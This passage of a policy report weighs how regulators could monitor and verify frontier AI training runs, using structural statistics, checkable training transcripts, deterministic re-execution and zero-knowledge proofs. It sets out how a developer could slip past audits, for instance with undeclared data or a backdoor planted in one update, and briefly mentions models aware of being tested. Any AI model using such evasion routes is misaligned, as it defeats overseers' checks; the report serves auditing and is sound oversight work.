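tokens before induction heads emerge ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where B is the number of passages in a batch and C is the length of each passage in tokens. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986. The model's size made no significant difference.

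For the largest K2 run, with 4,096 passages of 8,192 tokens in each batch, the formula gives about 3.3 billion tokens, or roughly 100 steps. This extrapolates to batches about 16 times larger than any that Aoyama and colleagues tested. If the estimate is even roughly right, the induction heads formed before the program saved its first regular checkpoint at about step 250. Aoyama and colleagues had the same problem with public models, because the earliest OLMo checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, which is probably too late to see the change. To capture the change, a reporting rule would have to require closely spaced checkpoints at the start of a run.

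Scores for known features can't reveal unknown ones. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) looked for new structures in the 3-million-weight model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. They used a sampler to disturb one attention head at a time and recorded how the model's loss on each token changed. This gave each token 16 numbers, one per head, which they turned into a two-dimensional map. Over four checkpoints, tokens that complete a repeated pattern moved away from the rest as the induction heads formed. They also noticed a previously undescribed cluster containing spaces and line breaks, which they named the "spacing fin". This cluster led them to parts of the model that count such tokens. Models trained from four different seeds produced similar maps.

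A regulator would value structural monitoring most for finding something unexpected. But people had to interpret the maps by eye, and the method of flattening 16 dimensions into two distorts distances, so it would be difficult to write a rule for when a map has changed enough to report.

The responses are more practical than the maps. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, used similar measurements on a 9-billion-weight reward model, which scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Their model favoured long and heavily formatted answers. They measured how each training example would affect that bias, reweighted the examples and retrained the model. Accuracy on the questions where style pointed to the wrong answer rose by 14.2 percentage points. The experiment shows that a statistic of this kind can predict how changing the training data will affect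 a behaviour people care about, which is a stronger form of relevance than a correlation. It isn't evidence about detecting stages, because they measured only one finished checkpoint.

### How the candidates compare

| Statistic | Recipe | Reproducibility | Comparability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local learning coefficient | Not yet; researchers tune it by eye | Likely with identical settings and seed | Within one run only | Tracks stages in small models |
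| Sharpness | Nearly | Good | Poor, because it depends on how the weights are scaled | Mixed results |
| Behavioural phases | Good | Good with access to the training data | Good | Health check only |
| Score for a known feature | Good | Good | Good for similar architectures | Depends on the feature |
| Maps of unknown features | No | Partial | Similar across four seeds | Can reveal new structures, but none yet tied to danger |

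Researchers have also run these methods only on models far smaller than those at the frontier. In November 2026, Ji and colleagues named the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model and the 9-billion-weight reward model as the large earlier applications of the LLC and related methods. Behavioural phases have been studied in models with up to 12 billion weights. The largest K2 model has about 375 billion, more than 30 times as many.

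Scoring a known feature is the most promising format for a report, provided that researchers find better features to score. Induction heads help a model learn from its input, but every capable language model has them. Tracking a feature such as the model's awareness of being tested during training would be far more useful to a regulator, but none of these studies does this.

### Is it worth reporting any of them?

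Supporters mainly hope for early warning. In the 3-million-weight model, the heads that would later form the induction mechanism began to work together during the second stage, before the model's output measurably changed, so an alert then would have preceded the ability. But the researchers recognised the sign because they already knew what it would lead to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that LLC studies have matched changes to known events only after training, and that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition. The method of drawing boundaries makes prediction harder, because a plateau is only recognisable once the curve has moved on. The one successful forecast here, the formula for induction heads, uses only the batch size and passage length and requires no monitoring.

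A more modest use of a structural statistic is to trigger extra evaluations. It would only need to show when someone should look, not what had changed. Developers can already choose such a trigger under the EU's Code of Practice. Regular tests, say at every 10% of the planned compute, might catch the same changes without any new theory, so developers should keep those tests and treat structural changes as a reason for additional ones. A developer should never be able to skip a scheduled evaluation because the statistic appeared not to change.

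The statistics could also help investigators after an incident by narrowing down when a behaviour first appeared. But the checkpoints are better evidence for this than any number computed from them, because investigators can test checkpoints directly for the behaviour and apply methods that didn't exist during the run. This argument therefore supports a duty to keep checkpoints more than a duty to report statistics.

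The most serious objection is that nobody has linked these statistics to dangerous capabilities. Regulators use compute as a filter even though it doesn't measure danger either, but compute has a long record of tracking general capability. The LLC has no comparable record in large models. The studies of stages also mostly cover pretraining, although a model may become riskier during reinforcement learning. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning and predicts that a model should move in stages from simple strategies to complex, more successful ones.

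Researchers could now test whether structural changes are linked to changes in capability, which has not been established. They could take an open model with many saved checkpoints, such as K2, run capability tests on all of them, and check whether large jumps in the scores coincide with structural changes more often than expected by chance, and more often than they coincide with changes in the loss. A negative result would be a good reason to drop the idea of reporting structural statistics.

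The smooth Pythia curves are weaker evidence than they seem for another objection, that large models may change too gradually for stages to be useful. Each Pythia batch had 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, so the formula puts the emergence of induction heads at about step 400. Urdshals and colleagues started measuring at step 2,000 and would have missed it. A single figure for a whole model may also average out a change in one part. Measuring each component separately could reveal more, but it would produce many more curves and chances of a false alarm.

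Even a single curve can easily produce false alarms. If a developer compares 100 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and flags any change larger than two standard errors, it should expect about five flags by chance even if nothing has happened. Harmless decisions, such as a new mix of data, could cause more. A stricter limit and a repeat calculation with different settings would remove many of these false alarms. A structural change alone should lead to an evaluation rather than a pause, because an unnecessary evaluation takes some staff time, while an unnecessary pause could leave thousands of chips idle.

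Computing time is a minor objection. Hoogland and colleagues needed about 200 hours on one A100 chip for all the checkpoints of their tiny model, but cut this to about two hours on another type of chip by running fewer chains. Urdshals and colleagues needed about 3.5 hours on an H200 chip for one estimate on the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of weights, as Hoogland and colleagues found it roughly did, one estimate for Llama 3.1 405B would take about 205 chip-hours. A hundred checkpoints would take 20,500 chip-hours, less than 0.1% of the roughly 27 million in the training run. Storing the weights of those checkpoints at 16-bit precision would need about 81 terabytes. Finding engineers who can run the sampler properly is probably a bigger obstacle than computing time or storage.

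On balance, the evidence supports a voluntary trial with auditors but not a legal duty to report the statistics. In a trial, developers would report them alongside capability tests, and nobody would treat the statistics as proof of safety or danger.

### A draft report entry

The entry below is for an imaginary model with 70 billion weights, and all its figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
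| Statistic | Local learning coefficient, whole model, during pretraining |
| Recipe version | 1.2, fixed before the run began. Calibration on a deep linear network: true value 512, estimate 508 ± 6 |
| Probe data hash | SHA-256, beginning 9f41c07e; 20,000 passages of 2,048 tokens, none of them in the training data |
| Settings | nβ 30; γ 300; step size 10^−6; 4 chains of 200 steps, first 50 discarded; batches of 32 passages; same seed at every checkpoint |
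| Values with error bars | Step 20,000: 210 ± 6. Step 22,000: 214 ± 6. Step 24,000: 251 ± 7. Step 26,000: 253 ± 7. Full series of 60 checkpoints attached. Errors are standard deviations over five repeat estimates |
| Flagged changes | Rise of 37 between steps 22,000 and 24,000; the limit is 20. The rise remained with nβ at 15 and at 60. No restart or change of data in that interval |
| Action taken | Cyber and biology evaluations on both checkpoints within three days. No score rose by more than the test's margin of error. Run continued; both checkpoints kept for five years |

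The recipe and the limit have to be set before the run starts. Otherwise a developer could try several settings and report the one with the flattest curve. The error bars also need a definition, because a developer could make a change look more or less significant by choosing between the spread across individual chains and the spread across repeat estimates. In the regression model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, individual chains differed widely, while repeat estimates with different seeds varied much less, with an average standard deviation of 4.2.

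An auditor who doubted the entry could rerun the recipe once on each of the checkpoints just before and after the flagged rise, instead of recomputing the whole series. This would take about 140 chip-hours, if the compute needed grows in proportion to the model's size and the number of sampling steps. The auditor should also rerun it on a few unflagged checkpoints picked at random, because a dishonest developer would be more likely to leave out a change than to invent one.

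## Keeping a training transcript that an auditor can check

An auditor can confirm a statistic by recomputing it from a checkpoint, but this doesn't show whether the checkpoint came from the run the developer described. To check that, the auditor needs a training transcript, which records the data and their order, the code, settings, random seeds and checkpoints, so that someone could repeat the run. The developer commits to this record with hashes during training, and the auditor later repeats a few randomly chosen parts of the run. This is difficult mainly because of the cost and because two computers can do the same calculation correctly and get slightly different answers.

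### Shavit's design

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system for governments that want to verify rules on large training runs, including one another's. It has three parts:

- On the chip, firmware (built-in control software) copies the model's weights out of memory at random moments and records a hash of each copy. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each snapshot covers only a slice of it.
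- In the data centre, the developer keeps a transcript of every run. When an inspector finds a snapshot, the developer must produce a transcript that would lead to those weights.
- In the supply chain, governments track AI chips from the factory to their owners, so that inspectors know which chips exist and can sample from all of them.

The snapshot links the transcript to what the hardware computed. A slice of the weights contains millions of numbers or more, and the training data and settings determine them almost completely. To pass off a false transcript, a developer would have to find one that happened to produce the same numbers.

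Shavit also calculated how many chips an inspector would have to examine. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100, and each saves a snapshot about once every ten days. To have a 90% chance of catching a month-long run that used at least twice a limit of about 10^25 FLOP, the inspector would need to examine 771 chips a year. With a limit of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, the number falls to 60, because a larger run occupies more of the chips. The calculation assumes that chips work at their peak speed. In real runs they work more slowly, so a run needs more chips and is easier to catch.

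The chip and supply-chain parts would mostly help against undeclared runs, and they need security features that many chips already sold don't have. A regulator could ask for the transcript of a declared run without any new hardware. But Shavit left open how to prove that a transcript is genuine, a problem he called Proof-of-Training-Transcript. He described a solution as a pair of procedures, one that the developer uses to train and report, and one that the auditor uses to check the report. A useful pair is "J-efficient" for a small J, meaning that checking takes at most time J. It is also "F-hard" for a very large F, meaning that nobody can, in less than time F, turn the true transcript into a substantially different one that the auditor would probably accept.

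### What the auditor has to establish

Shavit's design builds on Proof-of-Learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 to settle disputes over who owns a model. Only the developer that trained a model should have its intermediate checkpoints, so it can prove ownership by producing them and letting someone rerun the training between a few pairs of them. Forged transcripts have passed the checks in earlier schemes of this kind, so Shavit's design does not let the developer choose the starting weights or the order of the data.

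Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed that later design in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They call the problem Proof-of-Training-Data. It is harder than Proof-of-Learning because the possible forger is the developer, who knows the true run and might use more compute on the forgery than on training.

In their definition, a developer trains on a dataset D* with settings M*, and gets the final weights W* and a witness J*, meaning evidence of how the training went. A valid scheme must satisfy two conditions:

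Pr[auditor accepts D*, M*, J*, W*] ≥ 1 − δ₁

Pr[auditor rejects D, M, J, W*] ≥ 1 − δ₂, whenever D ≠ D*

The second condition must hold for every false account (D, M, J) that a feasible amount of computing could produce. Both δ₁, the risk of rejecting an honest developer, and δ₂, the risk of accepting a dishonest one, must be well below one half. The probabilities account for hardware noise and the auditor's and forger's random choices.

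In practice a scheme needs two properties. Uniqueness means that the developer can't find a second dataset on which honest training would have produced the same final weights. Faithfulness means that the auditor can detect checkpoints that didn't come from training on the declared data. Choi and colleagues call their tools heuristics and don't claim to have proved that they achieve either property. They also accept that any audit that uses much less compute than the original run will almost certainly miss a change to a handful of data points, so they aim to catch changes to a substantial fraction of the data.

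### The protocol, step by step

Combined with Shavit's suggestion that the developer commit to its data and settings at the start, the protocol runs as follows.

1. Before training, the developer hashes every item in the dataset, joins the hashes together with a short number of its own choice, and hashes the result. This gives the random seed:

   seed = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the data items, ∘ means joining end to end, and r is the developer's number, which allows several experiments on the same data. The developer commits to the seed, the code and the settings.
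2. Public programs turn the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data. The last items in that order become the held-out set.
3. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and immediately commits to its hash.
4. Afterwards, the auditor recomputes the seed from the data and checks that the starting weights and the order match it, and that the last checkpoint is the finished model.
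5. For every segment (the stretch between two checkpoints), the auditor runs tests that need little compute on about 1% of the data. The tests check whether the model has memorised the data it was supposedly just trained on, whether the held-out loss changes smoothly, and whether the weights moved about as far as in neighbouring segments.
6. The auditor reruns every segment that failed a test, plus some chosen at random, and compares the results with the reported checkpoints.

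Uniqueness depends mostly on the first step. If the developer changes even one comma in the dataset, the seed changes, which changes the order of the data and all the starting weights. The developer therefore can't work backwards from a finished model to a convenient dataset.

The memorisation test relies on a habit of neural networks: for a while, they do slightly better on text they have just trained on. Choi and colleagues measure this as

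memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on the training passage

and look at how it changes from one checkpoint to the next. Suppose the held-out loss is 3.00 at both checkpoints 7 and 8, while the loss on a certain passage falls from 3.00 to 2.94. Memorisation has risen by 0.06, which suggests that the model saw the passage between those checkpoints. A single passage proves little, but if the declared passages for a segment show no more of a jump than random ones, the auditor has a reason to rerun it.

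For the rerun, the auditor starts from the earlier checkpoint, trains on the declared data and compares the result with the later checkpoint:

error = distance between rerun and reported weights ÷ average distance the two moved

If both versions moved 10 units from the starting checkpoint and ended 0.5 units apart, the error is 5%. The auditor accepts the segment if the error is below a set tolerance.

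### What the experiments found

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. They trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints. They also tested published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. Pythia's developers had released the exact order of the training data.

Memorisation peaked at the checkpoint right after each segment, as it should. The effect was clearer in larger models and weakest near the end of training. In the billion-weight Pythia model, it was still visible when the researchers sampled only one data item in a thousand.

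They then simulated dishonest reports:

| False report | Result |
|---|---|
| Two different runs joined together as one | The weights jumped at the join, and the model had no memory of the earlier data |
| Averages of real checkpoints presented as training | Failed the memorisation test, with 1% of the data |
| Training on undeclared extra data | Memorisation test saw nothing; re-execution detected it |
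| Skipping some of the declared data | Memorisation test detected even a 5% cut in GPT-2, but worked poorly on the smallest Pythia model |

Not counting re-execution, the tests add about 1.3% to the computing the run requires. The auditor measures the loss on four samples per segment, each equal to 1% of the segment's data. Measuring a loss takes about a third of the computing of a training step, so the total is 4 × 1% ÷ 3.

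Regulators would probably care most about undeclared data, but the tests that need little compute are weakest there because an auditor can't test a model's memory of text nobody has mentioned. In the experiment, adding 5% of computer code to one segment made the weights move suspiciously far, so the auditor could tell which segment to examine. A modest addition to only a few segments could go undetected. Liu and Sharma later compared their own system with this statistical test and also found the test unreliable for added data.

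Some honest practices would also fail the tests. The K2 Team's averaged checkpoint, for example, would look artificial, so a transcript would have to list averaging as a separate step. The transcript should also record returns to earlier checkpoints, with hashes from the abandoned branches. The protocol can handle a change of data partway through a run if the developer commits to each new dataset and derives a new seed from it.

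Reinforcement learning is a bigger gap because the model generates its own training data, so the developer can't commit to that data in advance. Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to it. An auditor could in principle regenerate the model's answers from a checkpoint and a seed, but only if the software that produces the answers is as repeatable as the software that trains on them.

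### How many segments to check

If a fraction f of the segments is false and the auditor re-executes k segments at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)^k

because each check misses with probability 1 − f. This assumes that re-executing a false segment always exposes it.

| False segments | Chance of catching one with 50 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
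| 10% | 99% | about 28 |
| 5% | 92% | about 58 |
| 1% | 39% | about 298 |
| 0.1% | 5% | about 2,994 |

The number of checks needed depends on the fraction of false segments and hardly at all on the length of the run. The compute each check takes depends on the length of the segment. The largest K2 run took 450,000 steps, so a checkpoint every 250 steps would divide it into 1,800 segments. Re-executing 298 of them would take about 17% of the original compute, which is far too much for a routine audit. Fifty checks would take just under 3%. With a checkpoint only every 5,000 steps, there would be 90 segments, and 50 checks would repeat more than half the run.

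Shorter segments take less computation to check, but they require more checkpoints. Choi and colleagues suggest a way around this for future work. The auditor picks a segment, and the developer reruns it on its own machines, saving checkpoints at closer intervals. The auditor then picks one of the resulting shorter segments, and they repeat the process until the segment is short enough to check. This shifts most of the work to the developer but doesn't eliminate it.

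Checking during the run avoids the problem, because the machines still hold the weights from just before each update. Liu and Sharma's system has a 1% chance of replaying each update immediately. The probability that it misses all of m false updates is about 0.99^m, so it has a 95% chance of catching a developer that makes about 298 of them. In a run as long as K2's, 298 updates are less than 0.07% of the steps. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, the detection rates matched the theory almost exactly, and the largest model trained at most 19% more slowly.

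However, the checking program runs on the developer's computers. To keep it fast, Liu and Sharma rely on disguised code that they assume the developer can't alter or imitate. A regulator should be wary of that assumption if the developer has excellent security engineers.

Random checks are much better at catching widespread falsification than a single hidden change. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. If those points affected only one update, an auditor who replayed a random 1% of updates would miss it 99 times out of 100.

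### Storing the checkpoints

A model with 405 billion weights, such as Llama 3.1 405B, needs two bytes per weight at 16-bit precision, or 810 GB for each checkpoint. That is enough to run the model, but not to resume its training. The usual optimizer, Adam, also keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and uses them to decide how far to move. At 32-bit precision they take another eight bytes per weight:

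| Stored item | Bytes per weight | Size for 405 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 810 GB |
| Two optimizer averages | 8 | 3,240 GB |
| Total | 10 | 4,050 GB |

A hundred full checkpoints would take up 405 terabytes, and 1,800 would take up about 7.3 petabytes. The hashes need almost no storage, since a SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long whatever the size of the file. But once the developer has deleted a checkpoint, an auditor can't use its hash to re-execute training from that point.

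A developer could delete most of its checkpoint data without weakening the audit if the auditor chose random segments to re-execute in stages. At each stage, the developer would commit to the hashes of, say, a week's checkpoints, and the auditor would then choose the segments. The developer has to commit first because otherwise it could falsify the segments it knew would not be checked. It would then keep the full checkpoints at both ends of each chosen segment and delete the optimizer averages from the rest. Incident investigators would want the weights from every checkpoint, and keeping those would still take a fifth of the original space.

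### Why an honest rerun may not match

During training, computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after nearly every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In an example from *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), (10^8 + 10^−6) − 10^8 comes to 0 at 32-bit precision because rounding the first sum removes the small number. Subtracting the two large numbers first gives the correct answer, 10^−6.

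A training step contains an enormous number of such additions, and several things can change their order. A chip splits a long sum among many processors and may add the parts in whatever order they finish. Spreading the model over a different number of chips splits the sums in different places. Software may also choose a different method for the same operation after timing the alternatives. Results can also differ between chips from different makers, which can round intermediate results differently, treat very small numbers as zero or generate different random numbers from the same seed.

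These differences are tiny at first, but each step builds on the last. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that two runs with the same configuration can produce meaningfully different models because of effects this small. This is another reason for an auditor to rerun short segments from saved checkpoints instead of the whole run.

The easiest response is to set a tolerance. The auditor reruns an honest segment several times, sees how much the results vary, and accepts anything within that range. Choi and colleagues do this, so their protocol doesn't need exact repetition. But a tight tolerance will sometimes reject honest developers, and a loose one leaves room for small deliberate changes to the weights, which the protocol can't detect. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes another approach, rounding intermediate results during training so that the small errors don't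 build up.

Tolerances may become harder to set as developers move to less precise numbers. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, spread a model with 8 billion weights over four chips instead of two and counted how many of its predicted tokens changed. 18 times as many changed at 4-bit precision as at 16-bit.

The other response is to make training repeat exactly, bit for bit, so that the auditor only has to compare two hashes. Determinism means that the same machines with the same set-up always produce the same result. Reproducibility across hardware means that other machines do too, which is harder. Recent work puts very different prices on them:

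| System | What repeats exactly | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Training on the developer's own system | "Minimal", with no figure |
| Megatron Core, as Rhyner and colleagues report it | The same set-up on the same hardware | 2% more time |
| FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode, in Qiang and colleagues' tests | One operation, the backward pass of attention | Up to 37.9% lower throughput for that operation |
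| CertiSum | Training on AMD and Nvidia chips, in different layouts | 12–60% more time per step with larger inputs, 15–77% with smaller ones |
| OPEN-1B | Training on Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors | About five times slower |

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is the most relevant to frontier developers because it comes from a large company that made its training deterministic for its own reasons, to find hardware faults and trace the causes of loss spikes. Its engineers did this mainly by giving each processor its own space for partial sums and adding these up in a fixed order. Qiang and colleagues write that deterministic training is increasingly standard in industry, and they made the slow attention operation up to 1.28 times faster by rescheduling its work.

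OPEN-1B shows that a month-long training run can be made exactly repeatable, but that this can be expensive. Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 chips for about a month. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can rerun a step on a single ordinary computer and check whether its hash matches the published one. When engineering problems interrupted the run, the team used the hashes to confirm that each restart repeated the earlier steps exactly.

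Their software was 5.2 times slower than standard software on the full cluster, and about 6.7 times slower when it also computed the hashes. To limit the slowdown, they trained at 8-bit precision, and the loss ended about 0.2 nats higher than in a comparable 16-bit run. A commercial developer would not accept either the slowdown or the higher loss for a frontier model.

CertiSum suggests that the overhead of reproducible training could fall a lot. At 4-bit precision, the inputs are so coarse that the usual 32-bit sums are often exact, whatever the order of addition. In one experiment, this was true of 99.2% of results. The software checks for this with little computation and uses slower, exact arithmetic where the check can't confirm that a sum is exact. A model with 8 billion weights trained identically on AMD and Nvidia chips, though only for 200 steps.

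Frontier developers don't need reproducibility across hardware if the auditor can use the same kind of machines. Determinism would then be enough, and developers already seem willing to accept its overhead. Finding a place to do the rerun is harder. Shavit proposed a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, where the auditor could run checks without taking the data or weights away. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call such shared infrastructure "a tall order" for rival governments. A company and its domestic regulator have less reason to suspect each other of sabotage, so a sealed-off part of the company's own data centre might be enough for them. Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually remove the need for shared access.

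### Recomputing structural statistics

A structural statistic fits into a transcript easily, because it is the output of a fixed calculation:

statistic = F(checkpoint, probe data, settings, seed)

If the developer has committed to all four inputs, an auditor can repeat the calculation and compare the results. The commitment shows that the checkpoint hasn't changed since the developer filed its hash, re-execution links it to the checkpoints before and after it, and the recalculation confirms the statistic. Without the commitment and re-execution, a developer could report an accurate statistic for a checkpoint from a different, more stable run.

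The statistics differ in how much else the auditor needs to see.

| What the auditor needs besides the weights | Statistics |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Size of each layer's weights; distance between checkpoints |
| A seed | Prefix-matching score for induction heads, which uses random tokens |
| Probe data | Held-out loss; sharpness; the rounding test |
| Probe data, sampler settings and a seed | Local learning coefficient |
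| The training batch from that step | Training loss and gradient norm |
| The whole training dataset, or word counts from it | Behavioural phases |

OPEN-1B's records show that the weights that attention uses to match tokens with one another stopped growing after roughly 120 to 180 billion tokens, which anyone can confirm from the checkpoints alone. The held-out loss ended at 2.58, which an auditor can confirm with the final checkpoint and the test text. The gradient norm reached 6.88 at step 43,737 and made the program skip five updates. To confirm that figure, an auditor would need the exact batches of training data and would have to rerun up to 100 steps from the last saved checkpoint.

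For a commercial developer, the training data are among the most sensitive parts of the transcript. Statistics that don't require them would therefore be easier to include in an audit, and most of the structural candidates don't. The local learning coefficient needs only a probe text, which an auditor could supply. Its sampler is subject to the same rounding differences as training, but an auditor can allow for these by checking whether the developer's estimate and their own agree within the reported error bars.

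None of these calculations uses the optimizer averages, so an auditor could check the structural statistics throughout the run even if the developer kept only the weights from most checkpoints. The auditor would need full checkpoints only for the segments chosen for re-execution.

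## Proving facts about a run without revealing it

To re-execute part of a training run, an auditor needs the weights, the code and usually the data. A developer might refuse to share these, especially with an auditor from a rival country. A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer keep them secret and still convince the auditor that a statement about the run is true. The cryptography is well established, but producing a proof takes far more computing than the original calculation. Whether a proof is practical therefore depends mostly on how much of the run it covers.

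### One training step with hidden numbers

A simple example is a model with one weight, w = 3, which predicts by multiplying its input by w. For a training example with input x = 2 and target y = 10, the model predicts 6. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is (6 − 10) × 2 = −8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 3 − 0.1 × (−8) = 3.8. The developer wants to prove that it carried out this step correctly without revealing the weight, the example or the results.

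It first writes the step as three equations, where p is the prediction, g the gradient and w′ the new weight:

p = w × x

g = (p − y) × x

w′ = w − 0.1 × g

Next the developer commits to every value. A hash would fix each value, but many proof systems instead use commitments that anyone can add together or multiply by a known number without opening them. The auditor can therefore combine the commitments to w and g into a commitment to w − 0.1 × g. The developer then only has to show that this commitment contains the same number as its commitment to w′.

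Multiplying two hidden numbers takes a random challenge. To prove that p = w × x, the developer picks two random numbers, say 5 and 7, and uses them as masks:

(3 + 5t) × (2 + 7t) = 6 + 31t + 35t²

The developer commits to the masks and to 31 and 35. The auditor then picks a random value for t, say 4. The developer reveals that 3 + 5t is 23 and 2 + 7t is 30. The auditor uses the commitments to check both figures and to confirm that the right-hand side equals 23 × 30, or 690. The auditor can't work out the weight from the 23, because the auditor doesn't know the mask, and in the arithmetic these systems use, every possible weight fits some mask.

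If the developer had committed to a false prediction of 7, the two sides would agree for at most two values of t, whatever other numbers it chose. Real systems can pick t from more than 10^70 values, so the developer has practically no chance of passing the check with a false prediction.

The auditor now knows that the developer did a correct update on some hidden example, but not that the example came from the declared dataset. To show this, the developer must also commit to the dataset and prove that the example belongs to it. Regulators should also be careful with the term "zero-knowledge". Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that people in the blockchain industry often use it for proofs that are only succinct, meaning short. A succinct proof can still leak information about the hidden values.

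### What a proof has to cover

| Claim | Example | What the proof must cover |
|---|---|---|
| The developer executed every step as declared | These weights came from this dataset and this code | Every step, or a random sample if the auditor accepts some risk |
| The run never exceeded a bound | Training compute stayed below 10^26 FLOP | A running total, and enough of the run to show that the declared steps are the real ones |
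| A final checkpoint has a certain property | Its loss on this text is 0.75 | One calculation on one checkpoint |

Proving every training step is infeasible for large models. In a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Kaizen, a 2024 system, takes 882 seconds to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier with about 10 million weights. At that speed, proving 450,000 steps one after another, the number in the largest K2 run, would take more than 12 years.

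*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains why proofs are so slow. AI chips are fast at arithmetic with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long. A proof must also account for every intermediate value in the calculation, so the prover has to commit to these values and move them in and out of memory. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and the step fits on one chip only because the prover works through the layers one at a time.

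Proving a step of low-rank fine-tuning takes about 1,000 times as long as performing it, for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. This kind of fine-tuning trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Xia and colleagues found that, for the 7-billion-weight model, the work connected with the unchanged weights took about 11.5 seconds whether the input had 64 tokens or 2,048, while the work for intermediate values rose from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds. The overhead would be higher for pretraining, because every step changes every weight and the prover would have to renew its commitments each time.

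Better chips would help, but it isn't obvious which operation they should speed up. Xia and colleagues measured six proof systems and found that no single operation took the most time in all of them. Memory can also be a limit. One step for the 13-billion-weight model needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte chip has, but took 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte chip.

### A design for frontier pretraining

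In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a way to verify a frontier run for about 2–10% extra training cost (*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*). They quote Baker and colleagues' earlier estimate of roughly 500,000-fold overhead. The new figure is much lower mainly because the developer trains on its GPUs as usual, records hashes as it goes, and proves only small random samples of the work.

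**Prior commitment.** Before training, the developer publishes

H(H(specification) ∘ R(dataset) ∘ R(starting weights))

where H is a hash, ∘ means joining end to end, and R is a Merkle root. To get a Merkle root, a program hashes every item, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and continues until one is left. The developer can later prove that an item belongs to the set by supplying one hash per level, about 30 for a billion items. The specification describes a complete training step, including the layers, the optimizer, the random seeds and the order in which chips add numbers. It stays private.

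**Network observation.** A developer could invent consistent hashes for a run that never happened. To prevent this, the auditor installs a device on the cables between the servers that hashes the messages passing through. The developer must later show that the declared calculation produces those messages. A weaker version uses signed software on the cluster's own network cards. Neither version captures traffic between chips inside the same server.

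At every step, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer, such as its input and output, into Merkle roots, which the developer publishes in a chain. The auditor chooses a random seed before training but reveals it only once the chain is final. The seed determines which steps, layers and values to check.

When the auditor challenges a step, the developer reruns it from stored weights and feeds the results to a proof program as hidden inputs. The program checks that they match the published hashes, then recalculates a sample. One matrix multiplication can produce tens of millions of numbers, of which the program checks 4,605. If 1% of all the numbers are wrong, the chance of missing every error is 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20. Sampling reduces the work roughly 100,000-fold. The program also checks the GPU's floating-point arithmetic, including the rounding, whereas earlier systems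 proved a fixed-point approximation of it.

The design has three kinds of proof:

- A genesis proof comes first. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the developer proves that it ran one full training step on them from the starting weights. This ties the declared procedure to a calculation that the hardware has performed.
- In-training step proofs cover randomly chosen steps of the run, either while it is going or afterwards.
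- An ex-ante attestation is a limit that the developer declares before training and that every later step proof enforces.

For a compute cap, each step proof includes a running total:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + compute of step t ≤ declared maximum

Suppose a developer declares a maximum of 4 × 10^25 FLOP and plans 100,000 steps of 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP each. The total would reach the limit after about 105,000 steps, and the developer could not produce a valid proof for any step beyond that. The developer makes the total public without revealing the specification behind it.

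A developer trying to hide compute could use a larger model, more steps or more data than it declared. A wider model would have weight matrices of the wrong shape, and extra layers or steps would cause extra network traffic. If the developer used ten times the declared data, 90% of the steps would contain undeclared examples, so checking two random steps would expose it with 99% probability. If it used only 10% more data, the auditor would need to check 49 steps for the same confidence. These checks would cost only an estimated $15,000–25,000 for the whole run, but they would not close the distillation loophole.

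### What the 2–10% leaves out

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues base their estimate on a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B with a budget of $100 million.

| Item | Share of training budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training deterministic | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight chips |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate |
| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps (81 terabytes) | Under 0.1% | Estimate |
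| About 10,600 proofs, most of them very small | 0.33% | Estimate |

The only measured figure comes from a much smaller model and a fairly easy way of dividing the work among chips. Large runs often also split each layer across the chips in a server. Existing software can make the resulting additions deterministic, but it reduces the bandwidth between those chips by 64–89%. A custom program might avoid most of that loss, but nobody has tested one on a full run.

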